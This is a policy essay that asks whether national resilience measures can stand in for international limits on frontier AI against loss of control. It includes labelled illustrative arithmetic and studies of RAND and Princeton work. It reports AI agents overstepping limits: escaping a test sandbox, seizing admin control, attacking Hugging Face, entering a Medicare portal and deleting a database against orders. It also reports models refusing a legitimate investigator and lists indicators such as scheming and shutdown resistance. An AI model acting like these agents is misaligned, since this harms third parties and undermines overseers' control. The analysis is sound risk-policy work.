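# Can national resilience measures replace international limits on frontier AI as a defence against loss of control?

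## What is being compared, and what would count as a substitute?

Loss of control is one of the risks that researchers and governments associate with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and the projects that build them. It would occur if a system, or many systems together, kept operating when nobody could direct or stop them. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this concern in the early decades of computing, and recent improvements in AI have revived it. In October 2025 the head of MI5, the British domestic security service, spoke of autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" as a possible future threat, according to a House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate.

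A government can defend against loss of control in two ways. It can adopt national resilience measures, which are domestic arrangements to notice a loss of control, stop it, withstand it and recover from it. These need no other state's consent. Or it can negotiate international limits, which are restrictions agreed between states on how far or how fast anyone develops frontier AI, with some means for each party to check that the others comply (verification). No binding limit exists, so resilience measures are for now the only option a government can adopt on its own, but whether they could replace a limit depends largely on what loss of control is taken to mean.

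### Degrees and forms of loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines loss of control as a scenario in which "one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside of anyone's control" and people can regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. The definition covers both recoverable cases, in which people regain control after great expense and damage, and irrecoverable ones. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes this the first division in its scheme for handling such incidents, because a response plan is useful only where recovery is possible. Gruetzemacher adds that an irrecoverable outcome need not mean extinction, since humanity might survive at the margins of a world it no longer runs.

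Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some think human extinction is plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour first. The *International AI Safety Report* names three conditions that would all have to hold: a system capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that offers the opportunity. International limits on development hold back capability, while most national measures leave capability unchanged and either reduce the opportunity or deal with the consequences.

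Many AI systems misbehave in ways that don't amount to loss of control, and Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) have tried to distinguish the two. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In 130 works on the future of AI, they found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 gave enough detail to estimate the economic damage. From these they derived three degrees of loss of control.

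Stix and colleagues use "deviation" for events that do some harm but that people can easily stop. Their examples include a coding system that deleted an entire database although its user had told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought something when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Deviation covers damage up to about $1.4 billion. They based this limit on a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, and adjusted the figure for inflation.

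Loss of control above that line is "bounded" if people can contain it, though perhaps with heavy losses. In one scenario, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, and work at hospitals and ports slows drastically. Staff eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. Eight of the 12 detailed scenarios are bounded. The other four end in human extinction, the standard example of "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible.

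The dollar figures deserve little weight, because Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate to plot both severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Their graph therefore cannot distinguish a brief disaster from a milder one that nobody can end. If people survived but lived under systems they could never again control, the outcome would fit neither "bounded" nor "strict" well, but it would clearly be irrecoverable, so the simpler division into recoverable and irrecoverable covers it. It is still useful to treat deviation separately. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Apollo Research, 2025), a summary of the same work, points out that policymakers who do not distinguish the degrees risk overreacting to minor failures and preparing too little for serious crises.

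The remedy for loss of control also depends on whether it is adversarial or accidental. In the adversarial form, an AI system works against the people who try to direct it or shut it down. The accidental form involves no such aim, and Gruetzemacher's examples are groups of AI systems that interact too fast for human oversight, or that compete for energy or financial liquidity until they exhaust it. An adversary adapts to whatever the authorities do, so Gruetzemacher recommends escalating measures, each of which stays in place until officials have verified that the threat is gone. Breaking the coupling between the systems stops an accident, so an automatic circuit breaker may be enough, like the rule that halts share trading when the market falls rapidly.

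Gruetzemacher also files gradual loss of control under accidents. In this form, people come to depend on AI systems over years, lose the skills to manage without them, and eventually cannot collectively decide to switch them off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives this form its own heading, with good reason, because it involves no incident. Stix and colleagues call it a "creeping problem", in which nobody can pinpoint when control was lost. Circuit breakers, incident reports and emergency powers all need an identifiable event to trigger them. A limit on new frontier systems would also do little about a society's dependence on the systems it already has. Neither national measures nor limits fit the gradual form well, so the comparison between them is clearest for the adversarial and accidental forms.

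The *Singapore Consensus* includes one more route to loss of control, in which people deliberately release highly autonomous systems. A government would have to prevent that human fault, even though what follows may look adversarial.

### What governments could do alone, and what they could agree on

A state cannot act on an event it does not know about, so monitoring and incident reporting come first. The British government commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to study preparedness for loss of control. According to the House of Lords Library's summary, RAND's July 2025 report recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection. The report also asked governments to consider compulsory reporting and safeguards for whistleblowers.

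Emergency powers give governments the legal authority to act on a warning. The most drastic is a last-resort power to order operators to switch off data centres or AI systems. Gruetzemacher thinks that regulators and firms could install automatic circuit breakers now with fairly little political difficulty. Preparing to escalate against an adversarial system is politically harder, since it requires national-security authorisation.

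Containment means cutting an uncontrolled system off from the computers, networks and power it needs. A contained system may resume as soon as the restrictions end, so Gruetzemacher puts a further step, neutralisation, between containment and recovery. Containment causes far more disruption as the scale of the incident grows. Isolating one data centre has mainly local effects, whereas a widespread shutdown of power and production could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

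Hardening means changing infrastructure before anything goes wrong, so that an attack fails or does less damage. Engineers might give power stations a physical shutdown that no cyberattack can bypass, or build robots that stop working unless human-controlled equipment regularly renews their authorisation. Hardening is especially important to this comparison because, according to Gruetzemacher, it can make some irrecoverable cases recoverable.

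International limits come in three main forms. One is a halt, which forbids development past a certain point. ControlAI, a nonprofit, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning hypothetical AI that would outdo people at every cognitive task. Such a ban would not cover less capable systems, while a broader halt would stop work on anything beyond the present frontier.

Under a cap on training compute, states would agree that nobody may use more than a set amount of computation to train a model. This limits an input rather than a result. Computation can be counted, but it tracks capability only roughly. Some existing rules already use training-compute thresholds to decide what risk management a developer must do. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that these thresholds have a weakness, because developers can now improve a model's performance after training by using more computation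 to run it. A cap on training compute would not limit those gains.

An agreed pace lets capabilities keep rising, but limits how fast they rise or requires developers to meet a safety condition at each step. It bans nothing permanently and mainly gives governments time, which they could use for the national measures just described. The assumption that the two kinds of policy will work together is therefore more explicit here than in a halt.

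Some international arrangements do not limit the development of frontier AI. For example, the Centre for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, proposes a symmetric off switch, a joint emergency response with which countries could quickly shut down systems that have escaped human control.

### Layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) offers a way to organise all these measures. It covers extinction from any cause, including asteroids and engineered viruses. They argue that a catastrophe must get past three layers of defence to end humanity. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe happens. Response lowers the chance that it becomes global once it has begun. Resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone or leaves survivors who can never rebuild.

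Each layer fails for different reasons. Prevention can fail because a small group did not foresee the harm, had an accident, or meant to cause it. It can also fail through lack of coordination, when many people each gain from an activity that endangers them all. Response fails if the damage is already large when people can first react, or if it then grows faster than they can act. Resilience fails if the harm reaches even people who live in isolation or have stored years of food.

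In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' scheme of prevention, response and resilience, an international limit is a form of prevention. A national power to stop a dangerous project is also prevention, but it applies only within that country's borders. Containment is a form of response. Hardening helps with response, and also with resilience where it keeps food and power flowing through a crisis. The phrase "national resilience measures" therefore covers much more than the scheme's resilience layer.

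The arithmetic of layers is simple. Let *p₁* be the chance that a catastrophe begins, *p₂* the chance that it then gets past response, and *p₃* the chance that it then gets past resilience. The chance of extinction is

*P* = *p₁* × *p₂* × *p₃*.

Halving any one factor halves *P*, whatever the factor's size. The entry on defence in depth at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, makes the same point. With chances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, the product is 0.01, and halving any of the three reduces it to 0.005. This seems encouraging for a government that cannot get prevention by treaty, because it could work on *p₂* instead.

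Each factor in the product is an average over many possible cases, which hides the fact that some cases of loss of control are irrecoverable from the start. These cases have a probability of 1 of getting past response, however good the response is. A government can therefore improve its response only to the other cases, and once it stops all of those, better response cannot lower *p₂* any further. Only prevention, or hardening that makes the irrecoverable cases recoverable, can reduce the remaining risk.

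Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that investing significantly in all three layers is usually best. Apollo Research puts prevention first. It advises governments to avoid or delay a "state of vulnerability", in which a single malfunction could set off a bounded or strict loss of control. If that state arrives anyway, it advises them to rely on layered defences.

### The test for substitution

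A substitute gives the same protection when the other measure is absent, while a complement works best alongside it. National measures can therefore substitute for an international limit only if, without the limit, they leave no more residual risk (the risk that remains after all defences are applied) than the limit would have left. National measures may be cheap, popular and well worth having and still fail this test. A country under a limit would presumably keep its ordinary defences, so the fair comparison is between strong national measures alone and a limit combined with ordinary national measures.

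The numbers below are invented to illustrate what the test requires. Nobody knows the real rates, and they may be far lower. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, though it concludes that even this justifies continued monitoring.

Suppose that 0.10 serious losses of control would occur worldwide each year, or one a decade on average. Of these, 0.02 are irrecoverable and 0.08 recoverable. National defences stop half of the recoverable cases before they do grave damage. What remains is

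0.02 + (0.5 × 0.08) = 0.06 a year,

or roughly one case every 17 years. Now add a limit that cuts cases of every kind by 80%, and keep the defences as they were. The residual falls to 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.012, about one case in 83 years. National measures would have to reach that figure unaided.

Better response alone cannot match the limit, because even if it stopped every recoverable case, the 0.02 irrecoverable cases a year would remain. If hardening made half of those recoverable, there would be 0.01 irrecoverable cases and 0.09 recoverable ones a year. To match the limit, response would then have to stop about 98% of the recoverable cases, letting through no more than 0.002 a year.

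| Invented case | Irrecoverable | Recoverable, not stopped | Residual per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, response stops half | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| Limit cuts all cases by 80%, response stops half | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| No limit, perfect response | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 |
| No limit, hardening converts half, response stops half | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| No limit, hardening converts half, response stops 98% | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

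Hardening by itself achieves little in this calculation (0.055 against 0.060), because someone still has to stop a case that has become recoverable. Unless hardening makes at least 40% of the irrecoverable cases recoverable, the rest alone would exceed 0.012 and no response would be good enough. Even if it made all of them recoverable, response would have to stop 88% of the total.

The sum favours national measures in one respect, since it counts an irrecoverable case as no worse than a recoverable one that the defences miss. If an irrecoverable case counts as only twice as bad, the limit scores 0.016, while perfect response with half the irrecoverable cases made recoverable scores 0.020. However, the limit's advantage depends heavily on its cutting cases by 80%. If it cut them by only two thirds, it would leave 0.02, no better than perfect response without any limit.

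The sum also treats the world as one country, which can mislead badly because defences differ between countries. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of regional resilience to nuclear war, pandemics, large cyberattacks and other global catastrophes, finds no place on Earth that is resilient to all of them. Australia is resilient to the widest range, but even it needs continued cooperation and trade. Suppose one country stops every recoverable case on its own territory, but half of all recoverable cases arise elsewhere and nobody stops those. The worldwide residual is again 0.06, the same as if every country stopped half of its recoverable cases. Stix and colleagues also observe that a strict loss of control can begin in one country and affect all of them.

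The rates would also change as AI systems improve. If serious cases only became more frequent, every line in the table would grow in proportion and the comparison would not change. It would change if a larger share of cases were irrecoverable. If half of the 0.10 cases a year were irrecoverable, perfect response would leave 0.05 a year and the limit would leave 0.015.

Limits can also fail. States may cheat or withdraw, and a rule based on one measure of progress may miss advances that show up only in another. If the limit has an even chance of holding and achieves nothing when it fails, the expected residual is 0.036, halfway between 0.012 and 0.06. Response measures that stopped 80% of recoverable cases would match that without any hardening.

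## Why do some strategists put resilience in the place of limits?

Some American strategists would base policy on resilience, for reasons that range from fear of war to distrust of emergency government. Three of their proposals come from RAND and one from two computer scientists at Princeton University. Most of these authors had dangers other than loss of control in mind, so their arguments need some adapting before they apply here.

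### Avoiding a war over AI

In early 2026 Michael Mazarr wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, that if the United States or China believed the other was about to gain superintelligence, it might start a war to prevent this. He was arguing against Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. His alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four elements.

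The first element is restraint and reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and they might cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. The second element is intelligence. American agencies would learn all they could about AI projects in China and elsewhere, and would set up reporting to detect misuse and possible losses of control. The third is continued investment in AI, so that the United States never falls decisively behind or has to act out of desperation.

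Mazarr's fourth and central element is society-wide resilience. Part of it protects the AI industry, which would hide, disperse, defend and duplicate its facilities so that no rival could destroy them in a single attack. The rest protects everyone else through much stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery, practice at running essential services when systems are failing, and work on keeping AI under control. The model is the nuclear peace of the Cold War, which in Mazarr's account held because each side could absorb a first strike and retaliate, so neither had much to gain by attacking.

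Resilience to foreign attack can, however, make AI harder to control at home. Hidden and scattered data centres are harder for an enemy to destroy, but also harder for their own government to find and switch off, and for foreign inspectors to count under any future limit. Mazarr includes alignment and control in his list but doesn't discuss this conflict.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, start from a similar fear. Mueller had already criticised the sabotage proposal with Rehman and Mazarr in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Frelinger and Mueller argue that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is dangerous because states expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. AGI is roughly AI that can do most important tasks at least as well as people. They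 propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They say explicitly that the strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it. They favour it because it should help whatever course AI takes and leave leaders with more options later.

*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog post, is a weak source, but it raises a difficulty for Frelinger and Mueller. According to the post, they doubt that a state could tell when a rival was close to AGI, yet they would create a national intelligence centre to spot dangerous military uses of AI in time. The two positions are compatible if a weapon in the field leaves more traces than a model in training. But this distinction doesn't help much with loss of control, which might begin on a developer's own computers before anyone deploys anything.

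### Fewer accidents as a competitive advantage

Brian Jackson, also at RAND, offers governments racing to develop AI a selfish reason to invest in safety. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) begins with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow studied systems with many parts that interact in ways nobody foresees. He argued that if the parts are also tightly coupled, so that events move fast and operators cannot isolate a failure, some accidents are inevitable however good the safety devices are. Companies are now putting AI agents into such systems, so Jackson expects AI accidents to become a normal part of economic life.

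Jackson describes competition over AI as five races: to develop AGI, to adopt AI across the economy, to dominate the world market, to gain military power, and to avoid a race to the bottom in safety. The race to develop AGI gets most of the attention, but the long-run outcome depends on the benefits each competitor accumulates over many years, minus the costs of accidents, misuse and social disruption. He gives an example in which the runner-up gets AGI later but has accident costs 5 percent lower than the winner's, and eventually overtakes it.

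Jackson draws this as a pair of curves without figures, so it is worth working out how long overtaking would take. Let *b* be the yearly benefit, *c* the winner's yearly accident cost, and *d* the runner-up's delay in years. After *t* years the winner has (*b* − *c*)*t* and the runner-up has (*b* − 0.95*c*)(*t* − *d*). The runner-up moves ahead when

*t* > *d*(*b* − 0.95*c*) / 0.05*c*.

The table uses invented values, with a benefit of 100 a year and a delay of three years.

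| Winner's accident cost per year | Winner's net gain per year | Runner-up's net gain per year | Runner-up ahead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | 543 years |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 63 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | about 10 years |
| 103 | −3 | 2.15 | at once |

A 5 percent saving decides the contest only if the losses from accidents nearly equal or exceed AI's benefits. Jackson acknowledges that resilience matters less where AI's benefits clearly exceed its costs. A government that expects accidents to do little damage therefore has little competitive reason to follow his advice, and it is probably also the least worried about loss of control.

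The argument still has political appeal. Jackson finds that neither the American AI Action Plan nor China's latest five-year plan treats managing AI risk as a source of national advantage, although both include measures against such risks. Many of the measures he proposes concern how firms deploy AI and need not slow developers, so governments that would refuse any limit might accept them.

Jackson does not offer resilience as a replacement for prevention. He sets the most extreme scenarios aside, but says this is neither a reason to ignore them nor an argument against prevention. His accounting could not cover them anyway, because an irrecoverable loss of control would end the competition for everyone, and no reduction in losses from ordinary accidents could make up for that.

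### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to arguing that resilience should replace restrictions. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that resilience should be the overarching approach to catastrophic risk. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of their economic argument but thought that AI's unpredictable dangers justified "extraordinary" government action, including restrictions on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also published by the Knight Institute.

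They give three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It restricts people because of predicted harm, before any has occurred. It puts the burden on the companies that make a tool rather than the people who misuse it. And it bypasses ordinary lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these marks a measure has, they argue, the stronger the justification it needs. Testing models before release has few of them, and they can see some use in it because it may give defenders extra time.

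Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly against nonproliferation, meaning efforts to keep dangerous AI capabilities in few hands. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and governments could enforce it to some degree because bombs require enriched uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor see no such bottleneck in AI. Openly released models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most, so a government trying to keep capabilities scarce would have to restrict open models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat all these restrictions, leaving a society that had relied on them unprepared.

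Resilience spreads the defence across society instead. When computer worms began to cause billions of dollars of damage, software makers paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their products automatically and improved how they delivered repairs, and nobody restricted access to the internet. Some tools find software flaws far faster than people can. These tools have been freely available for years, and defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do, now use them as standard equipment. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would target the steps an attacker must take after getting the information, by screening orders of synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

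They admit that this plan needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they doubt that the American federal government is good at providing any of these. They think restrictions tempt politicians partly because a president can impose them alone.

### The shared argument, premise by premise

These authors differ in many ways, but one argument for relying on resilience can be put together from their work:

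1. AI progress is gradual and uneven.
2. Its dangers therefore arrive as separate incidents, which societies survive and learn from.
3. Limits on development are unobtainable, or do more harm than good.
4. Resilience can start now, and it protects against many threats.
5. So governments should rely on resilience rather than on limits.

Mazarr defends the first premise most fully. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others, since subjects such as biology are too complex for even a brilliant system to master quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the history of electricity, which barely showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs before they gained much from it.

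That is good evidence about jobs and growth, but weaker evidence about danger. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this for misuse, since an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt a tool. A system that escaped control would not have to wait either. Uneven progress makes it unlikely that one state will suddenly dominate another in every field, as Mazarr's argument requires, but it is less reassuring about loss of control. A system might need only a few strong abilities, in computer security for instance, to escape its operators' control, and it could have these while remaining mediocre at biology.

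The second premise fits the history of cybersecurity well, because people could repair the damage after each attack. It fails for irrecoverable losses of control, which won't necessarily come last. If one serious loss of control in five is irrecoverable, as in the invented rates used earlier, there is a 20% chance that the first is irrecoverable, and the chance that the first three are all recoverable is only 0.8³, or about 51%. People could also learn from minor failures, but they would learn less about an adversarial system, because it adapts.

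Learning also takes time. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a Center for a New American Security study, Egan, Michaels and Withers support much of the resilience programme, including incident response and better information for government. But they warn that waiting to see what happens is "woefully inadequate" for many AI risks, because effective countermeasures take a long time to develop. Mazarr expected the first of a long series of alarming incidents within months of writing, and thought some could be very dangerous. If he was right, even gradual progress may leave little time between a warning and the next danger.

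The arguments on the third premise are mostly against policies other than a negotiated limit. Mazarr objects to limits that states enforce on each other by threats, and Narayanan and Kapoor object to nonproliferation. Nonproliferation lets the leaders advance and is meant to stop others from catching up, so it erodes as soon as they catch up. A limit on frontier development would hold back leaders and followers alike, if both were bound by it and obeyed it. Because followers are only months behind, such a limit would have to cover many parties. That makes it harder to negotiate but does not show that it would be useless. Cheaper training is a more serious problem, because it would let more projects stay under any cap on computation.

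Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. The charge that limits do harm therefore depends on that premise. A government that took seriously the possibility that AI is not normal technology would have to weigh that harm against the harm of having no limit when it needed one.

The fourth premise is the strongest. Better screening of DNA orders helps against natural and deliberate epidemics whether or not AI plays a part, and stronger hospital networks also resist ordinary criminals. Gruetzemacher, too, thinks resilience is politically easier than a pause. It is less certain that governments and firms will do enough. Jackson points out that firms may hesitate to protect themselves if careless neighbours can still expose them to damage, a problem that economists and security planners studied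 after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. The premises give governments good reason to begin with resilience, but they don't imply that resilience would leave as little residual risk as a limit would. Another RAND paper, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), treats the domestic and international tasks as inseparable. It argues that people can keep meaningful agency alongside AI only within a global security architecture that keeps competing powers reasonably stable.

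### What if AI speeds up AI research?

AI progress might not stay gradual. If AI systems took over improving AI, each generation could produce the next one faster, and capabilities might rise as much in months as they had in years. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of the sabotage proposal against its critics, argues that even a state's allies would have reason for alarm if it tried to automate AI development in this way, because they would share the risk of a loss of control. *Analytical Evaluation Report* raises the same worry about Frelinger and Mueller's argument, since the defences of a country that tried to endure such a period might adapt too slowly to protect it.

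Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule out a single moment at which AI begins to improve itself, but they think a gradual rise in automation is more likely and point out that developers already rely heavily on AI. They also expect other constraints to keep slowing progress, including the cost of computing and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. They cite an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Mazarr adds that superintelligence will probably require methods beyond today's language models, although he accepts that crossing a single, profound threshold could overturn his assessment.

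Gradual automation can still produce a sudden acceleration. Suppose AI does a share *f* of research work in almost no time, and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then runs 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast as before. At 50% automation it runs twice as fast, at 90% ten times, and at 99% a hundred times. The share could climb steadily for years, speeding up research only a little at first and a great deal near the end.

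The same formula shows how the gradualists could be right. If experiments that must wait for computers take up a fifth of the work, and nothing can shorten them, research never runs more than five times as fast. So the dispute depends largely on how much of AI research resists automation, which nobody yet knows with confidence. However, participants in a discussion reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) noted that experts' estimates of the time to AGI had shortened, and saw this as a reason to plan early.

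Narayanan and Kapoor's second answer is that AI does most of its good and harm once people deploy it, so the speed of research matters less than it seems. This is plausible for criminal misuse and job losses. But a developer that uses a new system for its own research gives it work, computers and perhaps wide permissions before any customer sees it, so slow adoption by the rest of the economy offers no protection in that case.

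Their forecast is also a median, and they attach no probabilities to it. A median is a sensible guide for labour policy, where being somewhat wrong is tolerable, but a defence against irrecoverable loss of control has to work in the less likely cases too. A government that saw even a one in ten chance of rapid acceleration would need to know how its resilience measures would perform in that case, and it could not learn this from the argument from gradual progress.

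### From war and misuse to loss of control

Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller mainly want to prevent war between states. RAND's *Stability* describes the research programme on the subject as aiming to prevent great-power conflict over advanced AI. Deterrence can serve that aim because a rival government has a country to lose. An AI system outside anyone's control might have nothing comparable that a state could threaten. To extend these strategies to loss of control, their supporters would have to show that a country able to survive a foreign attack could also stop a system already running inside its own networks.

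Some preparations would serve both purposes. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in a RAND exercise had three priorities: the ability to analyse AI and cyber incidents quickly, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan prepared in advance. This supports the case for starting early. However, the exercise is evidence of what people found missing in a simulated emergency, and it cannot show that a government with all three would have regained control.

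The extra step is different for Narayanan and Kapoor, because their resilience argument is mainly about misuse. A human attacker who wants to make a pathogen must still obtain materials and equipment, and defenders can intervene at each stage. They treat loss of control separately. In their account, a system's growing capability gives it growing power, which then allows it to escape control. They would use measures such as minimal access rights, constant monitoring and circuit breakers to keep capable systems from gaining the power to do catastrophic harm.

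These precautions are sensible, but they are a form of prevention, and each depends on the company or agency that runs the system, so a single careless operator could undo the work of many careful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, because it involves secret capabilities and needs a separate study. That leaves out projects where rivalry between states may be most intense and outside scrutiny weakest.

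## Would a government notice a loss of control in time?

A government usually learns of a loss of control only after several steps. First, a developer or a victim has to detect that something is wrong. Then someone has to work out that an AI system is responsible and who runs it. That person has to tell the authorities, and officials have to pass the news up to someone who can act.

An opinion article about military AI, Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, suggests a practical standard for "in time". People still control an operation if they can stop or contain unauthorised actions within the time the task allows. Before a government can even begin to respond, it has used up

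*T* = detection + attribution + reporting + escalation.

If *T* plus the response time is longer than the system needs to do grave damage, the warning comes too late. Because the times for each step add up, cutting one from ten days to one helps little if another takes two months.

### What should set off the alarm?

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for shortening this chain. In its scenario, an American company's AI system speeds up the company's own research until nobody can control the system, and some worried employees don't know whom in government to tell. The paper proposed that officials regularly interview developers' staff, run an expert hotline and place resident inspectors inside companies, as nuclear regulators do. It also proposed emergency plans with triggers agreed in advance, and drills to test them.

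A year later, RAND's study for the British government, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that there is no clear threshold at which a loss of control should start an emergency response, and that developers' safety frameworks take different approaches to escalation. Detection depends mainly on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers themselves, with little independent checking. A model may also behave differently under test than in use, and people can modify and run openly released models with hardly any oversight. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

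The most developed proposal for a set of triggers comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows a method that American intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to foresee missile launches and military build-ups. Analysts first agree on indicators, the behaviours they will watch for. An indication is evidence that one of those behaviours has occurred.

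They propose seven indicators. Three concern honesty: deceiving people, manipulating them, and scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal while appearing cooperative. Two concern power: resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. The sixth is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal that fitted its training task but does not fit its real task. The seventh is drift, a slow decline in how well a system keeps to its intended behaviour.

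Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then rate the overall danger on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 1, indications appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 adds isolated incidents in ordinary use, and Level 3 adds consistent patterns across several uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, the controls have failed and corrective measures no longer work. They decline to say which level the world had reached when they published in February 2026. Events that summer were the first serious test of the scale.

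### Three alerts before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on cybersecurity exercises in an environment that OpenAI had designed to keep them off the internet, but they got out and went looking for the answers to the exercises. OpenAI published a technical report in August with a detailed chronology that begins well before the attack.

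Around 26 May, an internal team noticed that agents were exchanging messages and that some had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, another alert led investigators to find that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI shut that system down and rebuilt it, then resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

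OpenAI therefore had three signs of trouble in the seven weeks before the attack. Its staff detected the activity but did not recognise what it meant. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' messages to each other or their significance, and it accepts that some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

The victim, Hugging Face, was quicker to recognise that an AI was attacking it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI system ran from start to finish. Hugging Face spotted the compromise by using language models to sift its security alerts, then used language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator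 from an attacker, so it ran an openly available Chinese model on its own computers. It reported the attack to law enforcement but could not say whose AI was responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another internal alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluation about five and a half hours later. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of these credentials during its own response, and the companies realised they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

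Attribution took nine days from the start of the attack, and it depended on the agents' owner investigating honestly and sharing what it found. A criminal group or a rival state might have said nothing. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) points out that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. An anxious government could easily have blamed the wrong country between 16 and 20 July.

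Outsiders have also had only a partial view of the early warnings. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis but limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The 27 June decision to let the evaluation continue predates that period, so the public account of it comes from OpenAI.

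### A Medicare portal and a British test

The warning to Australia took much longer. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking up public medical spending got round the restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems missed the intrusion. OpenAI found it in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and testing after the Hugging Face attack, and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion.

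Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) brings together details of the delay, mostly from the Guardian and OpenAI's own statement. If OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 15 August (the date is given only as mid-August), nobody noticed it for 58 days, and OpenAI then knew about it for another 26 before telling Australia. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and send a full account, but concedes that it should have shared its early findings sooner. It sent the notice to a public inbox that staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, checked once a day.

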